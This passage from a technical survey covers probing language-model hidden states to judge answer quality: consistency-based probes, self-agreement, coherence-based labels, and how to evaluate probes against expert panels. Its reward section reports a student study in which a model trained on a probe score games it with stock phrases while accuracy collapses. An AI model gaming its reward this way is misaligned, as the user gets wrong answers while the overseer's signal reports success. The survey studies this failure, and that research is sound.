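The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when one of the probabilities is zero. Each term rules out a trivial solution that the other allows:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
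|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true labels gave 83.7%. For one model, adding wrong answers to the prompt to mislead it lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. But the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "yes", and Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They describe a way to choose the reading without labels, but didn't use it for these results.

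Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, and let the probe output $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$. Then

$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

because $h$ is either 0 or 1. Suppose the question is "Is this a good essay?" and $h$ is 1 if the essay has more than 1,000 words. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for every long essay and 0 for every short one. Its loss is zero, although it only measures length.

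One reply is that training may never find such a probe, even if one could exist in theory. A linear probe can't use length directly, because the essay is equally long in the "Yes" and "No" versions, so both would get the same score. It could use length only if the hidden states combined the essay's length with the answer that follows it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't show which probes training finds, so they tested this.

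"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing movie reviews, then used unsupervised methods to find out whether each review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself, though according to the paper they might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer. In a third test, Alice's bias was only implied by her earlier answers. Almost half of the CCS probes followed it, while the other unsupervised methods mostly didn't. Probes trained on true labels worked well in all three tests.

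Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features of a model are likely to behave like truth, so a person could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since representing what many people and groups believe should help a model predict internet text. Their doubt seems even more justified for essays. A model probably represents what a strict examiner, a casual reader and a political opponent would each think of an essay, and each of these opinions is consistent under negation.

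Later researchers have tried to repair the method or at least show when it will fail. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalizes the hidden states differently to reduce the influence of distracting features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) traces much of the variation in CCS's accuracy to datasets whose paired statements differ in more than one way. Its version of the method also gives numbers that indicate how well a dataset isolates a single difference. Anyone who tried CCS on essays would find these numbers useful for spotting pairs that differ in several ways, but couldn't use them to confirm that an isolated difference is quality.

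Even without distractions, CCS assumes that one answer is true and the other false. If 60% of experts would accept an essay, the right outputs are 0.6 and 0.4, but the table shows that these outputs give a loss of 0.16. The confidence loss would push the probe toward a confident answer even though the experts disagree.

### Majority votes

A simpler approach is to sample several answers and treat the most common one as if it were correct. Each answer that matches it gets the label 1, and the others get 0. A probe trained on these labels estimates the probability that an answer matches the most common one.

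Voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from nine independent samples is then correct 73% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct only 27% of the time, so voting produces worse labels than single answers.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. If $n$ of $K$ samples give the majority answer, the self-agreement score is $n/K$. The researchers also asked the model to state its confidence in each sample and averaged this over the samples that gave the majority answer. Their combined score is the average of the two. If two samples both choose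 option B, with stated confidence of 90% and 80%, agreement is 1, average confidence is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925.

| AUROC by subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Self-agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
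| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Law (part of humanities) | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

In all three subject groups, combining agreement and stated confidence from two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. This is probably partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so stated confidence breaks many ties. The exact weights given to the two signals made little difference.

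The combined scores are lower outside mathematics, and lowest in law. Del and colleagues note that developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics, though they didn't test whether this causes the difference. The humanities tasks are also multiple-choice, so they test how well a model's agreement with itself predicts the right option in a law exam, which is far easier to measure than the quality of a legal argument.

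Long reasoning seems to make agreement less informative. When Del and colleagues ran one of the models with long and short reasoning at matched token budgets, agreement was a clearly weaker signal with long reasoning. In a long trace, the model may already consider and reject the alternatives that would otherwise show up as disagreement between samples.

Stated confidence also has problems. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on long reasoning traces. On AIME, the reasoning version's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24, against 0.75 for the ordinary model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning version's ECE was 0.70, against 0.62 for the ordinary model. Across two factual tests, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 questions and the reasoning version declined only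 76. So a model may become better at judging its mathematics but worse at recognizing facts it doesn't know, and an essay may well need both abilities.

Researchers can also use self-generated labels to train a model to estimate its confidence. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) reports better confidence estimates without labeled data, and uses them to decide when to stop sampling. But voting works only when answers can match. With essays, a program would have to extract something short to vote on, such as the recommendation, and an essay with an unusual but well-defended thesis would lose the vote.

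### Has the model settled on an answer?

Labels can also come from agreement within a single reasoning trace. In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether the answer a model would give partway through its reasoning matches the one it would give at the end. To get the labels, they cut traces at various points and made the model answer from the reasoning so far. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, then judged whether each answer matched the final one. The probes are linear and use the average hidden state of each step in the trace, compressed to 256 numbers.

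This target is different from correctness, as two invented problems show:

| Stopping point | Problem A (correct answer 15) | Matches final answer | Correct | Problem B (correct answer 21) | Matches final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (final) | 15 | 1 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect agreement probe would stop both traces at the second point. This is the right decision for both, because more reasoning on problem B would only use more tokens to reach the same wrong answer. A perfect correctness probe would never stop the trace for problem B. But anyone who read the agreement probe's score as a sign of quality would trust the 19 as much as the 15.

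Wu and colleagues trained their probes on 500 difficult mathematics and science questions, used 450 more to set the stopping threshold, and tested on 50. The probes cut reasoning by up to 60% without lowering accuracy. On three other benchmarks the reduction was at most 20%, and on one of them, MATH-500, the agreement probe was no more efficient than limiting the length of every trace. The agreement probe still generalized better than a probe trained on correctness, which was too confident. The researchers attribute this overconfidence to problems that the model can't solve.

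In one trace, the agreement probe's score was 0.72 when the model first reached the correct answer, 0.48 while it was rechecking, and 0.99 when it returned to the same answer. Wu and colleagues conclude that self-consistency is a "powerful indication of correctness". But on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, their probe tended to cut more from traces on questions the model got wrong even with its full reasoning, so a high score can also mean that the model is stuck. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) also cites evidence that longer reasoning can make models more confident in wrong intermediate hypotheses.

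On an essay, the probe would need a rule for which changes count, as noted earlier for this target. If only changes to the recommendation count, the probe might stop the model once it has decided that the tenant should sue, before it has worked out why. Another probe by Wu and colleagues may suit essays better. Its labels come from asking a language model whether each step adds anything new to the earlier ones, so a model planning an essay could stop when it is no longer adding new points to its notes. The labeling is harder because the language model has to compare each step with everything before it. The model could also stop adding new points when all the points in its notes are bad.

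### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for agreement among the labels themselves. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), starts with a set of unlabeled examples, such as pairs of answers with the claim that the first is better. It searches for labels that the model can predict from one another:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)) - I(D)$$

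Here $D$ is the labeled set, $x_i$ is an example and $y_i$ is its label. Given all the other labeled examples, the model assigns a probability to this label. If it assigns 0.9 to each of four labels, the sum is −0.42. If it assigns 0.5 to each, the sum is −2.77. The last term, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

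The search begins with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck on early mistakes. Without the rule against contradictions, the algorithm almost always ended up giving every answer pair the same label, which is useless even though it is perfectly predictable.

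Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on these labels. The same labels could train a probe instead. The table shows the accuracy of models fine-tuned on different labels, with the best CCS probe for comparison.

| Task | CCS probe | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
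| Alpaca: which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (one person per pair) |

The Alpaca result matters most for essays, because helpfulness has no answer key. The model trained on its own labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels. But each human training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people, so the human-trained model learned from noisier labels than it was tested on. A model that agrees with the majority on 68% of pairs also gets nearly a third of them wrong.

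A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Wen and colleagues used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 answer pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, with better scores on chat and safety but worse scores on mathematics and code. This suggests that self-generated labels may compare best with human labels where the human labels are least exact. The scores came from another reward model, though, so they don't show whether people would have preferred the assistant.

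ICM fails when the model doesn't already have the concept the researcher wants. In one test, Wen and colleagues counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better than any that didn't. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and its labels were no better than random. They designed the task to be impossible, but real standards can also be specific to one setting. A court may require a particular form of argument, or a teacher may want students to use the sources read in class. Labels based on a model's general idea of good writing would miss these standards unless the prompt described them.

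Describing the standard in the prompt may not be enough to make labels follow it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used political statements to test methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy examples. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that agreed more with its political leaning than with its accuracy. When the task was to label online comments for sexual explicitness, most methods' labels followed toxicity at least as closely. The objection of Farquhar and colleagues therefore also applies to features that occur naturally in the data. ICM's requirement that labels predict one another was meant to answer that objection, but labels based on political leaning can also predict one another. On political essays, such labels could easily reward a point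 of view.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherent labels often work. It treats coherence as a form of regularization, a preference for simpler explanations that keeps a model from overfitting. A set of labels has a short description if a pretrained model assigns it a high probability. A set with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits to describe, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 20. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available guide to which labelings are simple, because it has learned from so much data. This is a good reason to prefer the more coherent of two labelings that both fit some known answers. It is a weaker reason to trust coherence without known answers, and the paper itself calls the full training process semi-supervised.

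### When every answer repeats the same mistake

All these methods give a favorable label to a mistake that the model makes consistently. Suppose a tenant asks what happens to her lease if the landlord sells the building. In her country the buyer has to honor the lease, but most of the model's training text on the subject describes a country where a sale ends the lease, and the model repeats that rule every time.

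| Method | The same wrong rule every time | Ten good essays with different arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0, no sign of doubt | 2.30, the maximum |
| CCS | Zero loss if the probe gives "the sale ends the lease" 1 and its negation 0 | No single statement to negate |
| Majority vote | The wrong rule wins 10 to 0 | No majority |
| Match with the final answer | A match from the first draft on | No match, unless small differences don't count |
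| ICM | "Correct" fits the model's other labels about leases | Labels follow the model's general idea of quality |

Such mistakes also occur outside law, even in grade-school mathematics. In the study by Del and colleagues, Qwen3-30B's agreement with itself across eight samples predicted correctness on GSM8K with an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with about 0.76 for the other two models. Its wrong answers must have been almost as consistent as its right ones.

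The result on TruthfulQA is more hopeful. Many people answer its questions with a popular misconception, yet ICM's labels worked almost as well as the answer key with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so coherence doesn't always favor the popular mistake. ICM fell further behind the key with the 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the method depends on how much the model has already learned. For the tenant, a model trained on more of her country's law might help, but a hundred more samples from the same model would probably repeat the wrong rule.

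## How would one test a probe on an open-ended task?

Labels from an AI judge or from the model itself may be good enough to train a probe, but they can't show that the probe works, because a probe that copies their mistakes will score well. A convincing test needs labels from people who know the subject.

Suppose a probe scores a model's answers to questions about city policy, such as whether a town of 40,000 people should make its buses free. Each answer makes a recommendation and argues for it in about 600 words.

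### The target and the panel

The researcher first writes down the target, which here could be the probability that a randomly chosen policy specialist would accept the answer as advice to the town council, based on its evidence and reasoning rather than on whether they like the recommendation. The researcher should also decide at this stage what gain over simpler methods would count as success, such as the 0.05 gain in AUROC that *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* required.

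Five specialists then accept or reject each answer without seeing the probe's score or one another's verdicts. Suppose each accepts half of the answers and any two of them agree on 80%. Two people who accepted half at random would agree on 50%, so their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

Based on these figures, using one specialist's verdicts to predict another's would give an AUROC of 0.80. A probe that reached 0.78 against single verdicts would therefore predict them nearly as well as a second specialist would.

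*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.90 among experts who rated 700 chat sessions from 1 to 5. This measure also corrects for chance, and it counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. But the experts shared a rubric that a language model had drafted from extreme examples, so the figure mostly shows how consistently they applied the rubric.

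Medicine already has some of the material for such a test. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a part of HealthBench that contains 3,671 examples and 34 criteria for critical behaviors, such as referring emergencies. Several physicians validated the criteria, but an LLM judge applies them to new answers, so a test of a probe would still need people to judge those answers.

### Holding out questions and subjects

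All answers to a question should be on the same side of the split between training and test data. If four answers about free buses are in the training data and a fifth is in the test data, the probe may do well because it recognizes the question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that splitting answers this way, together with a scorer that had learned to prefer whichever answer came first, inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

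New questions about transport are still easier than questions about a subject absent from the probe's training data. The researcher should also train on transport, housing and schools and test on policing, then repeat this, leaving out each subject in turn. The result can depend a good deal on which subjects remain in the training data. Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, trained probes on student essays written for seven prompts and tested them on an eighth. When they removed one unusual prompt from the training data, average agreement with human raters on another prompt rose by about 6%, and agreement on spelling and other writing conventions rose by 23%.

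The researcher also has to choose the layer, the token and any threshold without using the test answers. Chi and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the units that combine information from different tokens, and reported the one that did best on the test. They acknowledge that their comparison with earlier systems therefore doesn't show that the probes are better. One of their models has 1,024 heads. On a test with 100 good and 100 bad answers, the best of 1,024 useless probes would reach an AUROC of about 0.63 by luck if their errors were independent. Real heads overlap a lot, so luck would raise the best score by less.

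### What the probe has to beat

A surface baseline is essential because ten visible features did better than the probes when Villuri and colleagues had small models write conclusions. The policy test also needs to compare the probe with an LLM judge, the model's stated confidence and a baseline that uses only the question.

In mathematics, a probe can outperform a judge. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared the two at five levels of difficulty for three models, using the judge's probability of answering "yes" as its score. The probe had the higher AUROC in all 15 comparisons, by 0.021 to 0.188. This may not hold for policy advice, where the judge can't recalculate the answer, but there is also no answer key for training the probe.

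The test should also be fair to the judge. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judge models to rate the same answers ten times. Even the most stable judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B rated the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied the two answers in over 40% of pairs.

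A simple remedy is to use the judge's probabilities for all the ratings instead of the one it writes:

$$S = \sum_n n\,P(n)$$

Suppose the judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.5, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 9 with probability 0.2. It gives another answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the expected ratings are 7.7 and 6.6. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, using expected ratings and a similar method based on the probability of "yes" raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points. A probe that beats only the written ratings may do so just because those ratings contain ties. The comparison should also include a text model trained on the same expert verdicts as the probe.

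A model's stated confidence is an easier baseline for a probe to beat. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68, because the models gave nearly all their answers the highest confidence. In medicine, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) compared the evidence grades that models stated with grades predicted from their activations. The predicted grades were about 25 percentage points more accurate, and 6 of the 22 models couldn't state a usable grade without examples. This is encouraging for probes on medical advice, but it also means that beating stated confidence is only weak evidence that a probe works well.

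Finally, the researcher should combine all the baselines and check whether adding the probe's score improves the combination. A probe could perform worse than the judge on its own and still detect errors that the judge misses.

### Calibration against the panel

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) explains that ordinary calibration measures are hard to apply to open-ended answers because the possible answers are unlimited and correctness depends on meaning instead of exact wording. A panel avoids this problem by giving each answer a yes-or-no verdict.

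However, one panel is too small to check an individual score. If exactly 60% of all specialists would accept an answer, the share on a random panel of five will differ from 0.6 by 0.17 on average, and the share on a panel of 20 by 0.09. A perfect probe would therefore appear wrong about almost every answer.

The researcher can instead group answers with similar scores. If the probe gives 100 answers a score near 0.6, about 300 of the panel's 500 verdicts should be acceptances. The researcher can then use how often the panel is unanimous to tell whether specialists are split on each answer or the group mixes excellent answers with terrible ones. If each answer divides specialists 60 to 40, all five will agree on only about 9% of the answers.

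### Comparing answers to the same question

Suppose the model writes five answers to each of four questions. Probe A detects only which questions are hard, so it gives every answer to a question the same score. Probe B distinguishes good answers from bad ones, but it also gives higher scores to all answers to hard questions.

| Question | Accepted | Rejected | Probe A, all answers | Probe B, accepted | Probe B, rejected |
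|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the council publish its spending? | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Should it repair the school roof? | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Should it cap rents? | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Should it make buses free? | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The ten accepted and ten rejected answers form 100 accepted-rejected pairs. Probe A ranks 64 pairs correctly, ties 32 and gets 4 wrong. Ties count as half, so its pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Only 16 pairs contain two answers to the same question, and Probe A ties all of them, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5. Probe B ranks all 16 correctly, so its within-question AUROC is 1, but its pooled AUROC is 0.36.

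Probe A has the higher pooled AUROC, but it wouldn't help the council pick the best of the five answers on rents. A random pick would be acceptable only one time in five, while the answer Probe B scores highest would be acceptable every time.

Probe A's pattern is common in real data. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Predictors that used a record of the agent's steps had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 when attempts at all tasks were pooled, but only 0.50 to 0.54 when attempts at the same task were compared. A score based only on each task's failure rate reached 0.945 pooled and 0.5 within tasks, but it can't be used in practice because it is calculated from the outcomes.

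*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found the same problem in measures of how certain a model is about its tokens. One measure had an AUROC of 0.799 when all questions were pooled, but only 0.583 among answers to the same question. On average, 99% of the pairs used for the pooled figure were answers to different questions, so that figure hardly reflected comparisons within a question.

Pooling subjects causes a similar distortion. If the model gives better advice on transport than on policing, a probe can raise its AUROC just by scoring transport answers higher. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can reverse the order of two methods. The policy test should therefore report AUROC for each subject, both across questions and within each question.

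### How many answers the panel has to judge

A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC. With $n_g$ good answers, $n_b$ bad answers and an AUROC of $A$,

$$SE^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_g-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_b-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_g n_b}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For an AUROC of 0.70, $Q_1$ is 0.538 and $Q_2$ is 0.576. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, the formula gives

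$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 99 \times 0.0485 + 99 \times 0.0865}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.037$$

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.77. That range is too wide to establish a gain of 0.05.

| Good answers | Bad answers | Standard error | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
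| 200 | 200 | 0.026 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The second row also has 200 answers, but its interval is much wider because only 20 are bad. A probe is therefore harder to test on a good model, which gives fewer bad answers.

Comparing the probe with a baseline on the same answers helps, because luck in the choice of answers affects both. If the errors in their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about the same as for one AUROC. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.05 then requires a standard error of about 0.018, which takes roughly 420 good and 420 bad answers. At 15 minutes per verdict, one verdict on each answer takes 210 hours, and five take 1,050. One could instead collect five verdicts on a random 200 answers, which is enough to estimate agreement, and one on each of the rest, for a total of about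 410 hours.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent answers. Suppose each question has five answers whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.3. A rough rule from survey statistics divides the number of answers by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 840 answers carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. Using more questions with fewer answers each would help. To get confidence intervals that account for this correlation, the researcher should repeatedly resample whole questions instead of single answers, as both the looped-model study and the study of reasoning failures did.

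Comparing answers within questions also takes many questions. If the probe ranks the accepted answer above the rejected one about 60% of the time, measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 questions with one answer of each kind. With two answers per question and half of all answers accepted, at most about half of the questions will have one of each, so the researcher would need at least 740 questions.

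Small tests have produced imprecise results even where labels were easy to get. In one test, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that adding hidden states to surface features raised the AUROC by 0.141, but there were only about 19 wrong answers and the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 new questions the gain was 0.095, with an interval of 0.038 to 0.157. In a test planned in advance, Bulut checked whether signals from the start of a solution improved on a question-only baseline. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so Bulut could neither confirm nor rule out a useful effect.

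### Stopping and choosing

Early exit uses a fixed threshold, so a score of 0.8 has to mean the same thing on every question. The researcher should let the model stop at 0.8, have it write its answer, and check whether the panel accepts about 80% of those answers in each subject. The panel should also compare these early answers with the ones the model writes after its full reasoning, since an acceptable early answer may still be worse.

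A probe used to choose the best of several answers only has to rank the answers to each question well. The panel can compare the probe's choice with a random answer and with the longest one, without knowing which is which. The test should use as many answers per question as the finished system will, because the highest of 64 scores is more likely to come from a quirk of the probe than the highest of two.

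### When the score becomes a reward

Training is the most demanding use of a probe, because the model changes in whatever way raises the score. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a course project by two Stanford students, illustrates the danger with the arithmetic game Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Their linear probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on new problems.

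The probe worked very well as long as it only scored finished solutions. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the system answered only the problems with a high probe score, about half of the total, it was right 98% of the time.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then continued training the model with the probe's score as the only reward. They tracked true accuracy but did not use it in training.

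| Training step | Average probe score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

In a separate evaluation that counted only the first answer in each solution, accuracy fell from 55.0% before this training to 23.6% after it. In a second run, which started from a weaker model, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 7.3%.

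The models had learned the style of a correct solution. Before this training, 15% of solutions contained at least three stock features, such as "let me", "step by step" or numbered steps, and these features were correlated with correct answers. After the second run, every solution had at least three, and the features were only weakly correlated with correctness. For example, given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

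This is student work on one game, and the students didn't repeat the reward experiment on a larger model. In the Stanford project, they kept the probe fixed but applied it to hidden states from recent versions of the model in training, whereas Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could therefore raise its reward by changing its hidden states as well as its text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) confirms that hidden states for the same prompt and answer change significantly between training steps. A frozen copy would have prevented that drift, though perhaps not the stock phrases, which are in the text.

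There is little other published evidence on using correctness probes as rewards. Yeung and Ramaswamy cite published work that found the same failure in reward models trained on human preferences. When Motwani and colleagues used rubric rewards for short stories, the rewards also rose without a consistent gain in quality.

The students noticed the collapse because a program could check every answer. They avoided it in another run by multiplying the probe's score by the program's verdict, which limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1. For policy advice, the specialists would have to judge new answers at several points during training. In the run that collapsed, a single check at step 20 would have missed the problem because the probe's score and the true accuracy had both risen slightly by then.

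### The nearest existing tests

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this whole test on essays, legal argument, medical advice or research plans. Three studies have run substantial parts of it.

| Study | Text the probe scores | Labels | Compared with | Compares texts on the same prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues | chat sessions | expert ratings from 1 to 5 | LLM judges | No |
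| Girrbach and colleagues | model answers | preferences and ratings from people or GPT-4 | the judges' written ratings | Yes |
| Chi and colleagues | student essays | scores from human raters | earlier essay-scoring systems | Yes |

Sun, Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a test in their use of expert labels. They add a positive and a negative prompt about the user's satisfaction to the end of each session, subtract one resulting hidden state from the other, and predict the expert rating from the difference. With Qwen3-14B, these predictions agreed with the experts at an alpha of 0.80. Used as judges, the much larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73 and Qwen3-14B reached 0.62.

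The probe was trained on hundreds of expert ratings, while the two Qwen judges had only instructions, so part of its lead may come from the labels rather than the hidden states. The sessions also contain the users' replies, and a reply like "that's not what I asked" makes the rating easy to predict. The researchers acknowledge that their method may work less well on single answers without such feedback.

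They also trained probes on public ratings of particular qualities. Agreement was 0.70 for verbosity, 0.54 for coherence and 0.50 for correctness. If these figures are comparable, verbosity is easier to predict from the hidden states than correctness, which is a good reason to include a length baseline in any test on essays.

Girrbach and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of judge models. In tests that compared answers to the same prompt, the probes recovered useful information where the judge's own output probabilities were poorly calibrated. But some of the labels came from GPT-4, and a probe that matches those labels may have learned GPT-4's preferences.

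The essay study matches the subject matter best. Because Chi and colleagues tested on one prompt at a time, their figures also measure agreement within a prompt. The best probe averaged 0.654 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The best earlier system reached 0.597, but that lead is unreliable because Chi and colleagues chose the attention head using the test essays.

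All three studies prompt a model to evaluate finished text, so they test whether hidden states can help grade writing. A correctness probe like those used in mathematics would have to use the states a model computes while it reasons and writes its own answer. Such probes remain almost untested on open-ended tasks.
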